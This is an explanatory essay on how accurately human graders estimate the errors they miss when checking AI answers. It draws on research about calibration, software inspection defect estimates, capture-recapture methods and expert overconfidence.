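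The second grader's average confidence is 92%, which is 22 points too high. They expect about one mistake but have made three. Their resolution is perfect, however, so rechecking the three verdicts they are least sure of would expose every mistake.

A common measure of resolution is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first grader's AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second grader's is 1.

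A grader must be well calibrated to estimate how many errors they have missed. A grader who passes 50 answers with 90% confidence in each should expect five to be wrong, even if they don't know which five. This works only if the grader is calibrated on the answers they pass. A grader who is underconfident when flagging answers and overconfident when passing them can look well calibrated overall and still underestimate their misses.

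### How AI explanations affect confidence

Long AI explanations can make people more confident in answers without making them better at telling which ones are correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions that a language model had answered and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. This is direct evidence about grading, although the graders were laypeople and the models, such as GPT-3.5, are now old.

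People who saw the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an average AUC of about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

Other participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. They were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

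Specialists might have benefited more from the long explanations, since most of these participants knew little about the subjects. When participants chose a different answer from the model's on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that calibration and resolution improved when the wording of an explanation matched the model's internal confidence. They showed this by selecting suitable responses from their existing data and did not test matched explanations on new people. Matched wording could help graders decide which answers to check first, but it would make matters worse when the model is confident in a wrong answer, because the explanation would sound certain too.

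An older experiment, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also found weak resolution. People judged factual claims using retrieved passages or AI explanations. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average confidence was above 0.6 both when they were right and when they were wrong.

People who use AI can also overestimate their overall results. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), they scored about 3 points above a reference norm but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. For example, a person who solved 13 problems correctly but believed they had solved 17 would think they had made three mistakes instead of seven.

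That gap alone doesn't show that AI caused the overconfidence. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* notes that people tend to overrate themselves even without AI. Stronger evidence comes from Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments and the film questions used by Marcoccia and colleagues, where people with AI were more confident than people without it, even though the AI was often wrong.

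*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) offers a likely reason. Instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to monitor their own work. Someone who struggles through a calculation can go back to the line where they got stuck, but reading a smooth version gives them no such line to recheck.

### Developers who estimated what they had missed

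A single confidence rating gives little information about a long answer that may contain several errors. In experiments, software inspectors have instead estimated the number of defects directly. If an inspector finds 15 defects and thinks that is 75% of them, the estimated total is 15/0.75, or 20, so 5 were missed. These experiments are indirect evidence about AI errors because people wrote the material, but they compared the estimates with a known number of errors.

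El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, tested 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. Each developer used a checklist to inspect one of three pieces of code and then estimated the percentage of defects they had found. Each piece was 375 to 666 lines long and contained 8 to 11 known defects, most of them planted.

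The developers' median estimate of the total was exactly right. Their estimates tended to be too high for one piece of code and too low for another, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their experience had no detectable effect on accuracy.

El Emam and colleagues call this encouraging, but a median of zero means only that the high and low estimates balanced. A quarter of the developers put the total at least 25% too low, and another quarter put it at least 21% too high. These errors look much larger when we consider only the defects that remain. Take a developer who has found 6 of 10 defects, so that 4 remain:

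| Error in the estimated total | Estimated total | Estimated number remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 25% too low | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| None | 10 | 4 |
| 21% too high | 12.1 | 6.1 |

About half of the developers' estimates were at least as far off as those in the top and bottom rows. One developer, who usually worked on a different platform, had found a much larger share of the defects than they thought.

The estimates could still be useful for deciding whether to inspect the code again. El Emam and colleagues found that using them almost never led to worse decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting, and often led to better ones when the quality standard was strict. That practice is a weak baseline, though, because the decision is the same however the inspection went.

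The developers were also well placed to judge, because they had just been trained in inspection and were doing a defect-finding exercise, which gave them good reason to think that some defects remained. A grader who has passed 50 sound answers in a row has less reason to suspect that errors remain.

An earlier study provides some evidence that reviewers have a sense of how well they did. Selby (1985), as quoted by El Emam and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.79 between the share of faults that code readers thought they had found and the share they actually found. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent bias. If every reader claimed to have found twice the share they actually found, the correlation would be perfect.

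People seem to do worse with requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. In *Evaluation of inspectors' defect estimation accuracy for a requirements document* by Biffl, Grechenig and Kohle (2000), most inspectors underestimated the total number of defects. The number of defects they had reported helped to distinguish those who estimated too low from those who estimated too high, so they may have based their estimates partly on their own count. Requirements are often written in ordinary prose, so this result may be more relevant to AI answers than the one from Bosch. It is also more worrying, because a grader who thinks few errors remain will stop looking.

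### The two-reviewer estimate

A second grader makes it possible to estimate the misses without asking anyone how well they did. Suppose one grader finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second grader found 6 of the first grader's 12, so they seem to catch about half of all errors. If their 10 errors are half of the total, the total is 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

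Together the graders found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so they missed an estimated 4.

Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. With small numbers, the estimate depends heavily on luck. If the two graders had both found 5 of the same errors instead of 6, the estimated number missed would be 7, and if they had both found 7, it would be about 2.

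The basic formula also fails when the lists have no errors in common, because it divides by zero. Chapman's correction adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end. Here it gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4. If two graders found 3 and 2 errors with none in common, it would give 4 × 3 / 1 − 1 = 11.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes every error is equally easy to find. Suppose there are really N errors, and the graders can recognise only a share A of them. If the first grader finds a share p₁ of the recognisable errors and the second independently finds a share p₂, their lists contain ANp₁ and ANp₂ errors, with ANp₁p₂ in common. The estimate is then:

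(ANp₁ × ANp₂) / (ANp₁p₂) = AN

So the formula estimates the number of errors the graders could have found, and leaves out the ones neither would recognise. If there were 30 errors and the graders could recognise only 20 of them, then with p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.5 they would find 12 and 10 errors, with 6 in common, as before. The formula would still estimate 4 missed errors, but the true number would be 14.

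*Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) shows the same effect in simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects. In one set of simulations, each inspector had a 45% chance of finding an easy defect and a 5% chance of finding a hard one.

| Hard defects | Median error in the estimated total |
|---|---|
| None | −3% |
| 10 of 30 | −33% |
| 20 of 30 | −60% |

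In the last case, the two inspectors would find about 9 defects between them, and the formula would typically give a total of 12. They would estimate that they had missed 3 defects when they had missed 21.

Real inspections have shown a similar bias. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) used inspections of requirements documents by software professionals at NASA. The researchers had a list of the defects, which had arisen naturally. The estimates were generally too low. With four or five inspectors, the better methods, which allow some defects to be harder to find than others, had median errors of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues advise against using capture-recapture methods with fewer than four inspectors, and few employers will want to pay that many people to grade the same AI answer.

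The bias can also be upward. In *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, which used requirements documents from a university course, estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. Estimates can also be too high if graders specialise. When one checks the arithmetic and the other the citations, their lists will have little in common even if they have found nearly every error. False alarms also inflate estimates, unless someone removes them before comparing the lists.

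With AI answers, the estimated total is more likely to be too low than too high, because both graders read the same persuasive text and may overlook the same errors. For example, if two runs of the same AI model found the same 71 of Litvak's 100 planted errors, the estimated total would be 71 × 71 / 71 = 71, which leaves out the other 29. A large overlap is therefore weak evidence that few errors remain, though a small one is still a good reason to keep looking.

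### What could improve the estimates

Graders could use planted errors to estimate how many errors they usually miss. In 1972, the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed estimating software defects this way. If a grader finds 8 of 10 planted errors and 12 natural ones, they have caught 80% of the planted errors. If they caught natural errors at the same rate, there were 12/0.8 = 15 in total, so the grader has probably missed 3.

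This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the natural ones, an objection Briand and colleagues also cite. If the grader found only 50% of the natural errors, the total would be 24, with 12 missed. A grader's score on planted errors is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the share of natural errors they find. It would still help correct a grader who believes they catch everything.

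It is less clear whether such feedback makes people better at estimating the errors they have missed. The Bosch developers gave their estimates before learning which defects they had missed, and they didn't inspect more code afterwards, so we don't know whether the feedback would have improved their estimates.

Employers could also ask graders how many errors they think they missed instead of how confident they are. This might remind graders that an answer may well contain an error even if they are highly confident in each part. A grader who is 98% sure of each of 50 claims should expect one to be wrong. If the claims are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

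The evidence on whether counting works is mixed. The Bosch developers estimated a share, and their estimates had no overall bias. People in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues overestimated their total score, even though they were considering all 20 problems together. Neither experiment compared a count with an ordinary confidence rating.

Averaging several people's estimates has better support. In *Investigating the accuracy of defect estimation models for individuals and teams* by Biffl, Halling and Köszegi (2003), 177 inspectors in 30 university teams inspected a requirements document. A team's combined estimates were more accurate than those of individuals and those of one of the best methods that used only the lists of defects. Combining estimates can cancel out individual biases, but not a bias that the whole team shares.

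Graders also need to be free to estimate honestly. El Emam and colleagues warn that inspectors who are behind schedule may exaggerate how much they have found so that a document gets approved. They recommend holding inspectors accountable for their estimates, because a study found that software cost forecasts were more accurate when the forecasters were accountable. Spot checks of passed answers would be one way to hold graders accountable.

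The estimates might improve most if graders recorded which steps they had checked instead of relying on a general feeling of thoroughness. This is partly a guess, but in the 2003 experiment by Biffl and colleagues, the way people read the document considerably affected the accuracy of their estimates.

Suppose a grader checks 25 of an answer's 40 steps and finds 5 errors. If tests with planted errors suggest that the grader catches 80% of the errors in the steps they check, those 25 steps contained about 6.25 errors, or one for every four steps, and the grader missed about 1.25. At the same rate, the 15 unchecked steps contain about 3.75 errors, so about 5 remain in all. Three quarters of these are in the unchecked steps, so a second reviewer should start there.

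However, the unchecked steps may differ from the checked ones. The estimate will probably be too high if the grader skipped easy steps, as mathematicians often do, and too low if the grader skipped steps they couldn't follow.

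## Whether expert status makes graders overconfident

Employers tend to give the hardest answers to their most qualified graders and then check those graders' work least. This makes sense only if experts can tell which of their own verdicts are likely to be wrong. People often warn that experts are overconfident, but the warning can mean three things. Experts may be more confident than novices simply because they are right more often, in which case their confidence is justified. Their confidence may exceed their accuracy by more than novices' does. Or feeling like an expert may itself make people overconfident, however much they know.

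Experts seem more confident. In *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment*, consultants reported an average confidence of 92%, while residents and fellows reported 75%. Some of this extra confidence is probably justified, since in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, the most experienced doctors were both the most confident and the most accurate.

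### Making people feel like experts

To test whether status causes overconfidence, researchers have to change how expert people feel without changing what they know. Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) proposed in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* that social norms entitle experts to be somewhat dogmatic, so people who feel expert become less open to other views. They called this the earned dogmatism effect. According to Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field*, 50 people in one experiment took either an easy or a difficult general knowledge test. In a radio report carried by WVAS (2015), Ottati said that people who had just succeeded responded in a more closed-minded way than people who had just failed.

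That comparison leaves open whether success closed people's minds or failure made them humbler. In direct replications, Calin-Jageman (2018) found the effect with only some of the methods of making people feel expert. Closed-mindedness is also different from overconfidence, since someone can dislike hearing other views and still judge their own accuracy correctly.

Evidence on overclaiming, or claiming to know things that don't exist, is closer to grading. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how well they knew financial terms, some of them invented, such as "fixed-rate deduction". People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of the invented terms, even after accounting for what they actually knew. Warning people that some terms were invented didn't weaken the link between feeling knowledgeable and overclaiming,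 so the overclaimers probably weren't just showing off.

Those results are correlations, but the last study in the paper was an experiment. Bownds (2015) recounts in *Overclaiming* that some participants took an easy geography quiz and others a difficult one. The easy quiz made people feel more expert, and they then claimed to be familiar with more places that don't exist.

A grader who meets an invented citation or theorem may likewise not look it up because it sounds vaguely familiar. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found that people who knew more overclaimed less, while people who merely thought they knew more overclaimed more. These experiments are indirect evidence because nobody in them was checking an AI answer, but they suggest that an employer who flatters graders without training them could make the problem worse.

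### Doctors who are wrong and sure

In the best-known study of professionals' confidence, Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave 118 general internists in the United States four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received the information in stages, as they would with a real patient, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
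| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Harder | 5.8% | 6.4 |

If we read the ratings as percentages, the doctors were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and 58 points on the harder ones. They may not have meant a 6 as "60% likely to be right", but however we read the ratings, their confidence was only slightly lower on the harder cases, while their accuracy fell almost to zero. More confident doctors also requested fewer additional tests. Harvard RMF's *Bold and Wrong* adds that the doctors mostly didn't seek more tests or consultations for the harder cases, although they did ask for more reference materials.

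This shows that doctors can be badly overconfident, but not that being doctors made them so. Meyer and colleagues had no novices for comparison, and people without special training also tend to be more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, a study with seven cases, similarly found that average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10 while accuracy ranged from 35% to 70%.

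Doctors' confidence is sometimes informative. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, internal medicine residents were about 0.9 standard deviations more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones.

Comparing overconfidence in experts and novices requires giving both the same task. Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, asked medical students, residents and certified dermatologists to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, choosing from three options for each.

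| | Overconfidence (points) | Resolution (gamma) |
|---|---|---|
| Certified dermatologists | 6.3 | 0.35 |
| Residents | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| Medical students | 14.8 | 0.07 |

Gamma compares a person's confidence in each of their correct diagnoses with their confidence in each of their wrong ones, ignoring ties. A gamma of 0.35 means that participants were more confident in the correct diagnosis in about 68% of these pairs, and a gamma of 0.07 means about 54%, which is close to chance. The dermatologists were therefore less overconfident than the students and better at sensing which diagnoses were doubtful. With fewer than 70 participants, the study can't rule out a modest difference between dermatologists and residents. Training also didn't eliminate dangerous mistakes. Across all levels, participants missed the cancer and recommended doing nothing in 12% of the judgements on melanomas.

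Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, found that experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment were less overconfident overall than nonexperts, and more confident when they were right. But when the experts were wrong, they were at least as confident as the nonexperts. This second finding matters more to anyone who relies on an expert grader, because an expert who misses an error may show no doubt.

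Even people who underrate themselves on average can make confident mistakes. In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, residents got 81% of items right but were confident in only 64% of their answers. Half still gave at least one wrong answer with confidence.

*Are experts overconfident?* (2023), a review of research from several disciplines, found that people classed as experts by experience or job title typically overrated the accuracy of their judgements. Results were mixed for people classed as experts because they did well on knowledge tests. This is a reason to select graders by testing their knowledge instead of by their experience or job title.

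### Why weather forecasters do better

Some experts are very well calibrated. Murphy and Winkler (1977) found that American weather forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Keren (1987) found similarly good calibration among expert bridge players who estimated the chance of making a contract, but amateurs were overconfident.

Both groups repeatedly make the same kind of judgement and get fast, clear feedback on it. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow knows by the next evening whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts can check whether it rained on 70% of the days given that chance. A doctor may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong, because the patient recovers anyway or goes to someone else. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, note that physicians often get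 no feedback on their diagnoses and that financial advisers may wait years to see how an investment turns out.

Comparing professions can't prove that feedback explains the difference, since forecasters also have good computer models and routinely think in probabilities. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from an experiment. People discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that had argued for either the right answer or the wrong one in earlier conversations. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people couldn't tell the good assistant from the bad one.

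These participants knew little about the subject. In a trial run of the questions, students choosing between two options got 47% right, no better than guessing. Someone who knows the field can partly supply their own feedback by noticing when the assistant contradicts a fact they are sure of. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people adapted to a poor adviser without feedback, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were.

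Graders seldom learn which errors they missed. If someone reviews only the 12 answers a grader flagged and finds that 10 are wrong, the grader learns that 83% of their flags were correct but nothing about the errors they passed. Years of such feedback could leave a grader well calibrated about the answers they flag but badly overconfident about the ones they pass.

Feedback can also backfire when it threatens an expert's self-image. Rutgers' *Expertise as a Liability?* describes research in which experts could become more overconfident after hearing that their predictions were wrong. Experts who first wrote a short paragraph about their values were less likely to react this way and learned from the criticism.

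### Experts' confidence when they check AI advice

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* is the most encouraging of several recent studies that give direct evidence about experts and AI output. In it, 20 residents judged estimates of cancer risk from breast images. Advanced residents gave correct estimates a median confidence rating of 5 and wrong ones a 1, while early-stage residents gave them 4 and 3. Advanced residents' odds of accepting a wrong estimate were 0.09 times those of early-stage residents. If an early-stage resident had a 50% chance of accepting one, an advanced resident would have about an 8% chance.

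Here the more expert residents felt strongly about the AI's estimates and were usually right to. Not every study finds that confidence matches accuracy so closely. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it didn't, but their confidence didn't track whether the AI was correct. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, experts looking for disease in the oesophagus stayed more confident than non-experts whether the AI was right or wrong. They also changed their minds in the wrong direction more often than non-experts did.

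*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, cites studies in which experts and self-confident people followed wrong AI advice less often. This could be stubbornness rather than good judgement, since anyone who ignores all advice will also ignore wrong advice. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* came close to ignoring all advice. They kept their own answer 86% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but adopted the AI's answer only 10% of the time when it was right and they were wrong.

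In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors who rejected a good AI system's advice were wrong more often than right. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, professors of otology rejected its advice 34% of the time, compared with 18% for residents. The professors' final diagnosis was correct in 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it, and the residents' in 22 of 78. The professors were better at choosing when to disagree, though 26 cases are too few to be sure.

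Fatigue, as well as overconfidence, might lead experts to reject good advice. Wolczynski and colleagues gave people sound AI advice on a series of personal finance decisions, without feedback. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of the advice as the series went on, but the drop was smaller when the AI sometimes stayed silent. Wolczynski and colleagues think that comparing each recommendation with one's own opinion is tiring, and that the AI's silences gave these people some relief. People who felt less knowledgeable tended to accept less advice when the AI sometimes stayed silent than when it always advised.

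### Experience with AI

A grader can also be an expert on AI without knowing the subject of the answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After giving a first answer, most participants saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly chosen to be right or wrong.

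| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

The figures are the estimated chances of changing an answer after AI advice. People who knew a little about AI deferred to it most, while complete beginners and the best informed were more reluctant. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. But the figures combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones, so they measure how much people relied on AI, not whether they relied on it too much. Also, only 25 people reached the top of the knowledge scale by answering both knowledge questions fully correctly.

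In the practice rounds, people got 2.65 out of 5 right on average, barely better than guessing, so a perfect score must often have been luck. Yet people with a perfect score later changed their answers after AI advice only 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Doing well by luck may be enough to make people trust themselves over an adviser.

When people used AI to solve law school admission problems in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, those with greater AI literacy were more confident but less accurate in estimating how well they had done.

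### When high confidence is earned

A defender of confident experts could say that their confidence is a side effect of being good at the job, and that an employer should care about missed errors, not modesty. An invented example shows how far this is right. An expert and a novice each grade the same 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and both are 4 points overconfident in the answers they pass:

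| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct answers flagged | 4 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
| Answers passed | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers among those passed | 4 | 12 |
| Share of passes that are correct | 95% | 85% |
| Average confidence in passes | 99% | 89% |
| Misses the grader should expect | 0.8 | 8.8 |

The expert and the novice have the same overconfidence gap, but the expert misses a third as many errors and raises a third as many false alarms. An employer who could hire only one of them should choose the expert, and comparing their gaps would not help with that choice.

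But the same 4 points make the expert's estimate of the remaining errors proportionally much less accurate. The novice expects 8.8 misses and has 12, while the expert expects fewer than one and has four. If graders ask for a second review only when they expect to have missed more than one error, only the novice will ask.

If the second reviewer catches 80% of the remaining errors, the novice's batch goes out with 2.4 errors on average, fewer than the 4 in the expert's batch, which gets no second review. The worse grader's batch therefore ends up better, but it takes an extra review. Reviewing the expert's batch too would reduce its errors to 0.8, or to 2 if the errors the expert missed are so hard to spot that the reviewer catches only half of them.
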